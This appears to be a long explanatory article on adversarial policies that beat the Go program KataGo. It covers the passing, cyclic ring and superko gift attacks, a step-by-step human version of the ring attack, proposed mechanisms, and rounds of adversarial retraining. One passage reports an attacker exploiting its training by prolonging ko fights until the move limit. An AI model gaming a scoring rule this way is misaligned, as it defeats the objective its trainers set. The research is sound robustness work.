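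Search provides further evidence that passing was a mistake under the rules KataGo was given. With a little search, KataGo evaluates the result if both sides pass, finds that it loses, and plays on. If it had been playing by human rules, passing would have remained a good move however long it searched. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, replied to the critics that the attack exploits a technicality "that KataGo was trained to be aware of". A commenter answered that such positions may have been so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn about them. Both can be right, since the policy network made a real mistake under its rules, but in a kind of position it had probably rarely encountered.

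The more damaging criticism is that the attack has little practical importance. KataGo's policy network suggests moves for the search, and few people use it alone. The abstract of the first version, as quoted by a player in the Online Go Server thread, reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits. But according to a LessWrong commenter, Wu could not get KataGo to pass in the published positions when it used even a tiny amount of search. Wang and colleagues then repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play. In the final version, the attack wins 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, or 88% if the attacker uses the recursive search. With that search, it wins 8% against 16 visits and no longer works against 32.

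Premature passing has caused trouble in practice, though. A former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled in the same thread that a cheat once found a way to make a bot pass too early and used it from several accounts. The bot's owner didn't answer the moderator's warning for several days, so the moderator shut down all the related bots. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots were back online after a few days.

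### A fix for passing and its side effects

Wang and colleagues removed the weakness with a few hard-coded rules. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, and it may not fill in that territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. Since the rules left KataGo's network unchanged, this confirms that the attacker had been winning because KataGo passed.

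The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The patch also makes KataGo tiresome for human opponents, because the program keeps playing long after the result is clear.

The patch also created a new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last two liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their own stones. Go players call this a *seki*, and neither player should play there. Once no other moves are left, the right choice is to pass, but the patch forbids it. In one example, KataGo could have passed and won by 8.5 points, but the patched version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5. The researchers discovered this when they trained another attacker, starting from an early KataGo network, and it repeatedly set up sekis. It beat the patched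 version consistently but lost to the unpatched one. An attack trained against a patched victim therefore also needs testing against the original.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then ran the same method again on a version of KataGo patched against the passing attack. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A copy saved at 7.6% of KataGo's training computation already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

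Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied games from different stages of training. At first the attacker won through scattered captures with no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by many small threats. This worked when KataGo didn't search, but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the targeted group was usually a ring. At close to 500 million steps, the attacker began to beat victims that searched.

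As the attacker got better against strong versions of KataGo, it got worse against the weakest one in the curriculum. When far ahead, the weakest version played more defensive moves than it needed to, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. Pelrine found no sign that it recognized the threat. The stronger versions had learned to avoid these unnecessary moves, which made them easier to trap.

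One game shows the finished pattern. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits:

1. The attacker opens with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%. A strong human would also be well ahead.
2. At move 20 the attacker starts to build a small group of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere the attacker stays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo.
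3. From move 74 it uses the "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's stones there join up into a ring around the attacker's small group, and the attacker closes in from outside.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring can't escape.
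5. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and the attacker wins by 83.5 points.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network gives it a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. The attacker captured the ring at move 273.

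Wu has suggested that Go programs have trouble evaluating groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in ordinary games. The attack needs room for the loop, and it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

These are the cyclic attacker's results at 600 visits per move:

| Victim's visits per move | Patched KataGo | Unpatched KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
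| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

The unpatched version did no better than the patched one, so the attack doesn't depend on a side effect of the patch. It also doesn't rely on the disputed scoring rule, since the attacker wins by capturing stones. A LessWrong commenter who had followed the earlier dispute thought this answered the complaint about technicalities.

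### How badly the attackers play otherwise

Tony Wang was the novice who completed the cycle test by beating both attackers. The game records in *Human games* show that Wang won easily, beating the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing attacker by 253.5 and 314.5 points, the last of which is close to the whole board.

In a selection of games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attacker beats KataGo by around 120 points when its trick works and loses by between 127.5 and 282.5 points when it fails. The losses are so large because the attacker gives away most of the board to get KataGo to build the ring, and has no other way to win if the ring survives. A player who was simply stronger than KataGo would have no reason to take that risk.

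### What more search does for the victim

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every line of play to the end and never make a mistake, but practical amounts of search help much less. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. By comparison, ELF OpenGo, another Go program, used 80,000 visits per move when it won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

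More search seems to make the victim somewhat harder to beat, but the table doesn't measure the effect precisely. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and the drop from 82% could be chance. To finish these games in reasonable time, the researchers also split KataGo's search over many parallel threads (1,024 at ten million visits), which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits.

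When KataGo searches more, the attacker might win less often for reasons other than KataGo's better judgement. KataGo might build fewer rings without recognising that they are dangerous. The attacker might also predict KataGo's moves less well, since its sampled search assumes a victim that doesn't search at all.

To separate these explanations, Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games, each at KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had used 1,600 visits in these games and chosen a losing move in all ten positions. When the researchers let it search longer, it ranked a winning move first in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore helps KataGo find a way out of a trap it is already in.

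The search formula may explain why so much search is needed. The value network rates the ring as safe, so positions in which KataGo ignores the threat score well until a line of play reaches the capture. The policy network gives little weight to the move that would save the ring, so the search is slow to try it. The further away the capture is, the more positions the search has to examine before the averages change.

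With further training, the attacker learned to set traps that KataGo had to search further ahead to detect. The researchers compared 25 games won by an earlier attacker, which had trained only against victims using up to 256 visits, with 25 games the final attacker won against a victim using ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself in the earlier attacker's games and 8.4 moves after it in the final attacker's games.

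Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and had it search them again with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are harder than average because they come from lost games, but a billion visits is far more than any normal match allows. Retraining didn't remove the weakness either, since Tseng and colleagues later trained a cyclic attacker that won 56% of games against a retrained KataGo that used 65,536 visits.

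More search does little for the attacker, which did best against a 4,096-visit victim with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Predicting the victim accurately matters more. The attacker lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those losses, the attacker had trapped the ring in a winning position and then let the ring escape. Its sampled search had predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so it delayed the capture.

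When the researchers replayed these five positions with the recursive search, the attacker found the right move in all of them. Three needed no more than 100 simulated victim visits, which adds about 60,000 visits per move to the attacker's search, far fewer than the victim's million. If the attacker had gone on to win all five games, it would have won 46 of the 50 instead of 41. The 82% in the table is therefore probably too low an estimate of KataGo's vulnerability at a million visits.

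## How people copied the attack, and why Go programs misjudge circular groups

Finding the cyclic attack took a lot of computation, but a person can learn it from game records. Kellin Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then played the attack himself without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, a public Go server. The bot had no connection to the research team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

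He even won after giving the KGS bot nine handicap stones. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and nine is normally the maximum. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine is a much better player than the attacker he learned from. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a LessWrong post about the attack, he was about a 6-dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. His wins still fit the cycle that marks a non-strategic exploit, because he beats KataGo, which at these settings is far stronger than any professional, and professionals are stronger than he is.

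### How a person plays it

The same post describes the human version roughly as follows:

1. Build a small group inside territory that the program controls, with barely enough room to live. Stones that already look dead can also serve as a starting point.
2. Let the program surround this group. Meanwhile, loosely surround the program's stones from the outside. The outer stones don't need to be safe, as long as they stop the ring from breaking out to the rest of the board.
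3. Fill the ring's liberties. A normal count may suggest that the program will capture first, but it usually doesn't try.
4. Ignore most of what the program does elsewhere. It tends to play small, slack moves, as Go programs do when they are far ahead, though a few of its threats need an answer.
5. Capture the ring, or start competing for territory once the lead is beyond doubt.

The attack has no fixed sequence of moves to memorise, so the player has to adapt the plan to each game. That takes sound basic skills, and most people couldn't do it.

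Pelrine did not have the KGS bot's weights, its network's outputs or a large collection of its games. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. Players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as the team knows, nobody had found or exploited the weakness on their own.

### Other programs with the same weakness

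Wang and colleagues also ran the attacker against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which it had never faced in training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

Even these low rates are surprising for such a weak player. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated $D$ points below an opponent should win a share of games equal to

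$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}.$$

Winning 3.5% of games corresponds to a rating about 580 points below the opponent's. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tony Wang applied this to the top-rated human player, then rated 3,828. Anyone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. ELF is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% of games against it should require at least the level of a top professional. But the attacker loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. Its wins against both programs came from the cyclic attack.

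David Wu, KataGo's developer, set up test positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three programs badly misjudged the circular groups. The attacker's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF therefore don't show that those programs judge such groups better than KataGo does. Wu thinks the win rates differ mainly because the attacker had trained against KataGo and not against the others, though some programs may also play in ways that make a ring harder to set up.

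People have had more success than the trained attacker. Wang and colleagues list games in which people used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. A video on Bilibili shows another Chinese program, Golaxy, misjudging similar positions. The video is weaker evidence than a win, because an opponent would still have to reach such a position in a real game. The person who posted it also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap.

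Go programs have shared weaknesses before. They used to misread *ladders*, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and misplayed a complicated opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers added specific countermeasures, such as an extra input to KataGo that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. Tony Wang takes the recurring flaws as a sign that programs with similar networks and training learn similar shortcuts.

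### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, a much stronger human beat KataGo with conventional play in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and the others had beaten it earlier. Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first to beat it in an official game.

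Shin received two handicap stones in each game, on terms he had chosen. He told Kim Eun-young (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he didn't think he had beaten AI and that an even game was still too hard for any human.

Shin also had much more time than KataGo. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승* (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026). *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Go Magic, 2026) describes the handicap and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

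Reports disagree about what the two stones were worth. The Yangcheng Evening News puts them at about 17 points. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives Shin a starting lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. Kim Mi-jeong writes that KataGo received 18.5 points in return for the stones. That would have cancelled the handicap, which is hard to reconcile with Shin's own account, so 18.5 points was more likely his lead. The 99% estimate may not reflect Shin's real chances, because Go programs learn to estimate winning chances from games between equally strong copies of themselves. Shin lost the first game with the same two stones.

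Shin planned to protect this lead. In the second game he opened with the Flying Dagger, which Go programs once misplayed, but he chose it because its long sequence fills much of the board and leaves less room to catch up. In the third game he avoided fights and built territory. He said afterwards that it had been hard to set aside his usual style and play so defensively. He also thought that KataGo's pursuit of perfect moves could be a weakness, because it doesn't play risky moves when it is behind.

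So Shin adapted to his opponent, but he won through general skill. The accounts of his two wins mention no captured ring, and he won by far smaller margins than the cyclic attacker did. Before the match, KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly even when it gave them two stones, according to a *Chosun Ilbo* assessment that Guancha cites.

The Yangcheng Evening News also describes a psychological disadvantage for human players. When a program leaves an endangered group undefended, its opponent tends to assume the program has an answer ready. The cyclic attack works because KataGo sometimes has no answer. This assumption may help explain why players took so long to find the weakness.

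If handicap stones measured strength in both cases, Pelrine, who gave nine, would be eleven stones stronger than Shin, who took two. The networks, hardware and time limits differed between the two events, and the 2026 program had presumably had several more years of training, some of it on circular groups. But these differences can't account for an eleven-stone gap in favor of the weaker player, because nine stones should have been enough for the KGS bot to beat anyone. Pelrine could overcome the handicap because a single captured ring can be worth more than all nine stones.

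### What goes wrong inside the network

KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays close to 100% until just before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues measured this error over whole games using *cross-entropy*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a prediction gave to the actual result. A prediction made with 99% confidence has a cross-entropy of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. In games that the attacker won, KataGo's error stayed high for most of the game, falling close to its level in ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The attacker's predictions were less confident and changed more slowly.

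To find where the error arises, the team compared a position in which KataGo's group forms a ring with one in which a single changed stone breaks the ring. The network processes the board in a series of layers, each made up of channels that hold one number, called an activation, for every point. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed sharply in a few channels.

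The team then fed the ring position to a later KataGo network that had trained on circular groups. Its activations differed from the original network's in much the same channels, so retraining seems to have changed the network where it responds to a ring. This narrows down where to look, but doesn't show what the channels compute or whether they cause the error. Researchers could test whether they cause it by copying the channels' values from one position into the other and seeing whether the evaluation changes too.

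Wu has proposed an explanation based on how the network passes information across the board. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that the numbers at each point are computed mostly from those at neighbouring points in the layer before. Information about distant stones mostly has to travel step by step through many layers. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, the total that it passes to a neighbouring stone $j$ is

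$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i},$$

where the sum covers the other stones of the group next to $i$. Each stone adds its own liberties to what has arrived from elsewhere and sends the result onward, but never straight back.

This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, apart from a correction for liberties that touch more than one stone. In a ring, the totals keep going round, so the same liberties are counted again. For example, a ring of 20 stones around a four-by-four area might have four liberties left. After 20 layers, a stone with no liberties of its own has received a total of 4 from each direction, so its count is already 8. After 40 layers the count is 16, and a group in serious danger looks safe. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine to explore a network of points and forget to mark the ones it has visited.

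A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. That would use more of the network's capacity, and training gives little reason to learn it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can recognise them.

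The LessWrong post's author doubted that this fully explained the error, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the failures depend on the loop. When he edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. These tests are good evidence that a closed loop triggers the error, but weaker evidence for the counting method, because any other method that fails on loops would give the same results. Wu was a little over 70% confident that his account was broadly right.

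Nobody in that discussion had found the counting method inside a network. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, had not looked at this attack. She knew of one group that had worked on a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. She expected a rough explanation of the attack would not be hard to find.

Tony Wang asked whether the fault lay with convolutional networks or with self-play, which researchers in multi-agent learning already knew could leave a program exploitable. One commenter answered that it could be both. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner when an opponent exploits it there, then lose to rings in another corner and forget how to avoid them in the first. Tseng and colleagues later tested the role of convolutions by attacking a transformer, a type of network in which distant points can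 exchange information directly, and the cyclic attack worked on that too.

Ordinary games would hardly have revealed the mechanism, whatever it is. The post's author had been certain that strong programs understood liberties, one of the few basic concepts in Go. If Wu is right, KataGo learned a substitute that gives the correct answer in more than 99.9% of games, so a tester who watched 1,000 ordinary games would expect at most one in which the difference could matter.

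### Whether such programs are superhuman

The title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* started an argument of its own. The author argued that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it consistently. The win still counts as the player's even if a computer found the method, just as it does for chess players who prepare with computers, friends and books. Nobody can memorise a complete tree of winning moves, so the player has to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it in each new position, which is a large part of skill at a board game. The author also doubted that Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-rated chess player, has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit in this way.

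One critic replied that people were using a strategy that an algorithm had found with a large amount of computation. The critic argued that if someone found a way to beat Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times, it would be debatable who had really beaten him. The critic also objected that the weakness might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew this after Tony Wang described the results against other programs. Another commenter said that, judging by the ratings, KataGo at 100,000 visits is far beyond human level, except against someone who knows its weakness.

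Who deserves the credit has little bearing on how reliable the program is, because once the method is public, KataGo can lose to anyone able to carry it out. But those losses don't invalidate its results against people who play normally, and Shin's match supports the ratings, since the best player in the world wanted two extra stones and still lost a game. Wang and colleagues use "superhuman" to describe results against the usual range of opponents, which is accurate, but the word is misleading if readers take it to mean that no human can win.

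One commenter saw the episode as good news because an AI had found a weakness that developers could now remove. By then, KataGo's training had included positions with circular groups for about two months.

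## Attempts to defend Go programs against new attackers

David Wu began retraining KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. Ordinary self-play rarely produces a large ring of stones, so Wu created a set of positions based on the attacker's strategy and had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them. Online players later found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added positions with those rings, and the share of games starting from the set grew to a few tenths of a percent.

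According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network released in May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original attacker without any search. With 32 visits per move, it won all 50 games that Wang and colleagues played. The team then trained the attacker further against this network, and the retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Testing only against the original attacker would have missed this remaining weakness.

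Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, then tested three defences against adaptive attacks: Wu's retraining, many alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

### What would count as a robust program

The team measured robustness in three ways: the least computation needed to train a successful attacker (training-compute robustness), the kind of mistake a program makes, and whether the program can correct that mistake by searching longer.

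A program is *human-robust* if it doesn't make losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Tseng and colleagues make this precise by imagining an all-knowing observer who chooses moments in a game at which a human takes over from the program. If the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, without the benefit of hindsight, the program isn't human-robust. The observer picks the moments because the human would otherwise have to predict where the program was about to fail. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits, such as beginners' unnecessary captures of dead stones, don't count.

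None of the programs the team tested meet this standard, since an amateur can stop the attacks almost every time. A player can stop a ring attack by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, the team measured the same rate against a copy of the program whose amount of search stayed fixed. Every defended program needed more search to beat its strongest attackers than to beat such a copy, even though the attackers play Go poorly.

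### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues first attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had been retrained on rings for a year. To find a different kind of attack, they started from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered rings. After further training, it won 91% of games against the retrained network at 512 visits without using a ring. The team considers KataGo superhuman from 64 visits.

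The attack depends on the *superko* rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. Take three points in a row, A, B and C. KataGo has a stone on B, and the other two are empty. The attacker's stones occupy the remaining points next to A and B, and KataGo's stones occupy the remaining points next to C. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. KataGo plays at A. Its two connected stones now have only one liberty, at C.
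2. The attacker plays at C and captures both stones. The capturing stone has only one liberty itself, at B.
3. KataGo would like to play at B and capture that stone. But this would leave a KataGo stone on B with A and C empty, exactly as before step 1, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker can connect its stone by playing at B.

The attacker sets up the surrounding stones so that the exchange revives one of its dead groups, which is disastrous for KataGo. A human player would avoid this by not playing at A, or by playing at C to connect the stone on B.

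Ignorance of the superko rule doesn't easily explain KataGo's mistake. KataGo trained under superko, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Tseng and colleagues also point out that the gift would not help KataGo even if it could recapture.

The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. Kellin Pelrine reproduced it by hand against a version using one visit per move, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the attacker must be more precise when KataGo searches more, which makes the method hard for people to learn.

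The gift attacker was much less successful against some other KataGo networks, probably because it had specialised in steering one particular network into the gift positions. Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudged these positions too, so the weakness was not new.

This attacker also learned to exploit its training process by prolonging games with *ko fights*, long series of captures and recaptures, until they reached the move limit. The software then scored the unfinished board, so the attacker could have learned to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. At one stage 59% of games ended this way. The team began counting these games as losses for the attacker, which cut the share to 22%, and then penalised them more heavily than an ordinary loss, which cut it to zero.

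### New rings after each round of retraining

The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker from May 2023 against a series of newer KataGo networks. The resulting attacker won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. Unlike the original attacker, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that retraining had left fewer shapes that worked, so the attacker had to aim for one of them.

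In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, again starting from the one from May 2023. The new attacker built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when the team stopped training because games against a deeply searching victim required too much computation.

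The newer attacker also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, after only 293 GPU-days of additional training. The earlier attacker, which was trained to beat that network, had won 27% after 1,098 GPU-days. Its win rate therefore understated how vulnerable the network was. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attacker had settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

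### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had used only a small share of special positions, which people had to write or collect. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues used more adversarial games and got the positions from play against the attackers. They began with the original attacker and the mid-2022 KataGo network it had beaten. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the improved victim.

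The victim played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. It still lost some of that skill, since the original KataGo network won 66% of games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits.

In every round, the victim quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of those games but seldom all of them, and it kept losing many when it searched very little. Each victim also remained strong against attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them.

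The attackers kept using rings but varied their size, their location and the stones inside them. The last attacker usually formed a very small inner group. To a human, these variations are subtle and make little difference to the defence. But each victim had learned to handle only the versions it had trained against, and it still misjudged the next one.

The final attacker won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Earlier, in rounds five, six and eight, the new attackers did badly against the victims they trained against, so someone who stopped after one of these rounds might have thought the defence had worked. But the final attacker later beat all the victims, even when they searched deeply. The researchers concluded that the weaker attackers had got stuck in training.

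The team also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate victims. Like the gift attacker, it started from the early copy that didn't yet use rings, but it still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits. After 500 GPU-days it was already winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, faster progress than the original attacker made against the original KataGo.

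*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how this attacker plays. The attacker first leads the victim to form *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The shape is normally efficient because if the opponent plays on one empty point, the owner can connect through the other. In one game, joints appear at moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 the victim's stones form a large ring. The attacker also leaves many stones in *atari*, meaning the victim could capture them on its next move. The victim can then fill its own last liberty when nearly any other move, including one of the captures, would have been better.

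More search protected the victim from this attacker much better than it had protected the original KataGo from the original attacker. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the victim used 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. A second new attacker, trained from the finished original attacker, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed once the victim searched deeply. The original attacker, by contrast, had improved quickly at high visits after learning to win at low ones.

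The nine rounds therefore made the program harder for new attackers with a limited budget to beat. But they didn't make it safe at 4,096 visits, where the final attacker from the alternating process won more than half its games. The new attacker's 4% win rate is also only a lower bound on how often such an attacker could win.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence used a *vision transformer* to test Wu's suggestion that the weakness comes from the way convolutional networks pass liberty counts from stone to stone. A vision transformer shouldn't need to do this, because it can combine information from distant parts of the board directly.

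Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch, using only self-play games. Training took 563 GPU-days, about 3% of what the original KataGo network needed. The transformer was weaker than a convolutional program with the same computing budget. Based on games against KataGo and players on the KGS server, the team estimated that the transformer reached top human level at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes it as just short of superhuman, while *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research non-profit FAR.AI, calls it superhuman.

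The original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its success rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Its rings tended to enclose small groups on crowded boards, and a human expert could reproduce the method. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

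So the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. This counts against Wu's explanation as a general account. KataGo's network could still make its mistake in the way Wu described, though, and the transformer could make a similar mistake for another reason. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. But the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally, and the team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

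*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates transformer layers with the convolutional blocks used in earlier Go programs. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet outplayed a convolutional network of similar size and did better on a set of ring positions from the original attack, but still got some wrong. These positions were fixed, so they don't show how ResTNet would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

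### What attack and defence cost

These are the main results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The second column gives each attacker's training computation as a share of its victim's, including what the attacker inherited from earlier versions. A dash means the two papers' main summary of results gives no figure.

| Victim and attacker | Attacker's share of computation | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
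|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, first cyclic attacker | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| May 2023 KataGo, retrained attacker | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 KataGo, gift attacker | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| December 2023 KataGo, cyclic attacker | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 KataGo, large-ring attacker | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine-round victim, final attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine-round victim, fresh attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
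| Transformer, retrained attacker | 467% | – | – | 78% |

Most of the 467% in the last row is computation inherited from the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took only about 400 GPU-days.

Stopping a known attacker takes much less computation than finding it. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim's results against the original cyclic attacker stopped improving after 14 GPU-days of retraining, less than 1% of the computation used to train that attacker. Across the whole process, the researchers used 18 times as much computation to train attackers as to train victims.

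This favours the defender only if the attackers are known in advance. To prevent new attacks, a defender has to find them first, which is the resource-intensive part. The attacker needs only one ring that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go.

They also report that all three defences increased the computation needed for a successful attack. For KataGo's official networks, whether this holds depends on whether one counts the training an attacker inherits from earlier attackers. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training. The attacker that won 75% against the May 2024 network had used 3,671, including inherited training. But someone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only 293 more, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. Adapting the original attacker to the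 May 2023 network had taken about 1,150. The win rates differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that each new official network took more computation to break than the one before.

### Proposals for a fully robust program

Because known attacks are easy to stop, Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. Nine rounds of training produced too few, mostly because each new attacker took so long to train. Their first proposal is therefore to find ways to generate attacks with less compute.

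One candidate defense is *latent adversarial training*, which changes the numbers inside the victim's network to provoke a mistake, then trains the network to cope with the change. In Go, this could remove the need to train an attacker to reach each bad position through legal moves. Another is *relaxed adversarial training*, which similarly looks for conditions that would make a system fail, without constructing a complete example. The team hasn't tested either method in Go. Both would have to produce internal changes like those a real ring causes, or the victim might learn to resist disturbances that never occur in play.

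The second proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly for play that no opponent can exploit. A program trained this way might discover rings and learn to handle them before anyone used them in an attack.

The last proposal is to let the program keep learning while it is in use, so that it could adapt while an attacker is still looking for an exploit. KataGo's retraining was a slow version of this, and its developer took months to close each gap. Faster learning would deny the attacker a fixed target, but it would help less with an open-source program, because an attacker can download a copy and perfect the attack in private before using it.

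### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. A larger convolutional network appeared in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because their attack software didn't support it. According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the new models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August. By mid-November, the strongest network on the site was kata1-tf3-b11c768, whose name suggests that it is a transformer. According to a September update, training problems had probably made the transformers weaker than they should have been, so further gains were likely.

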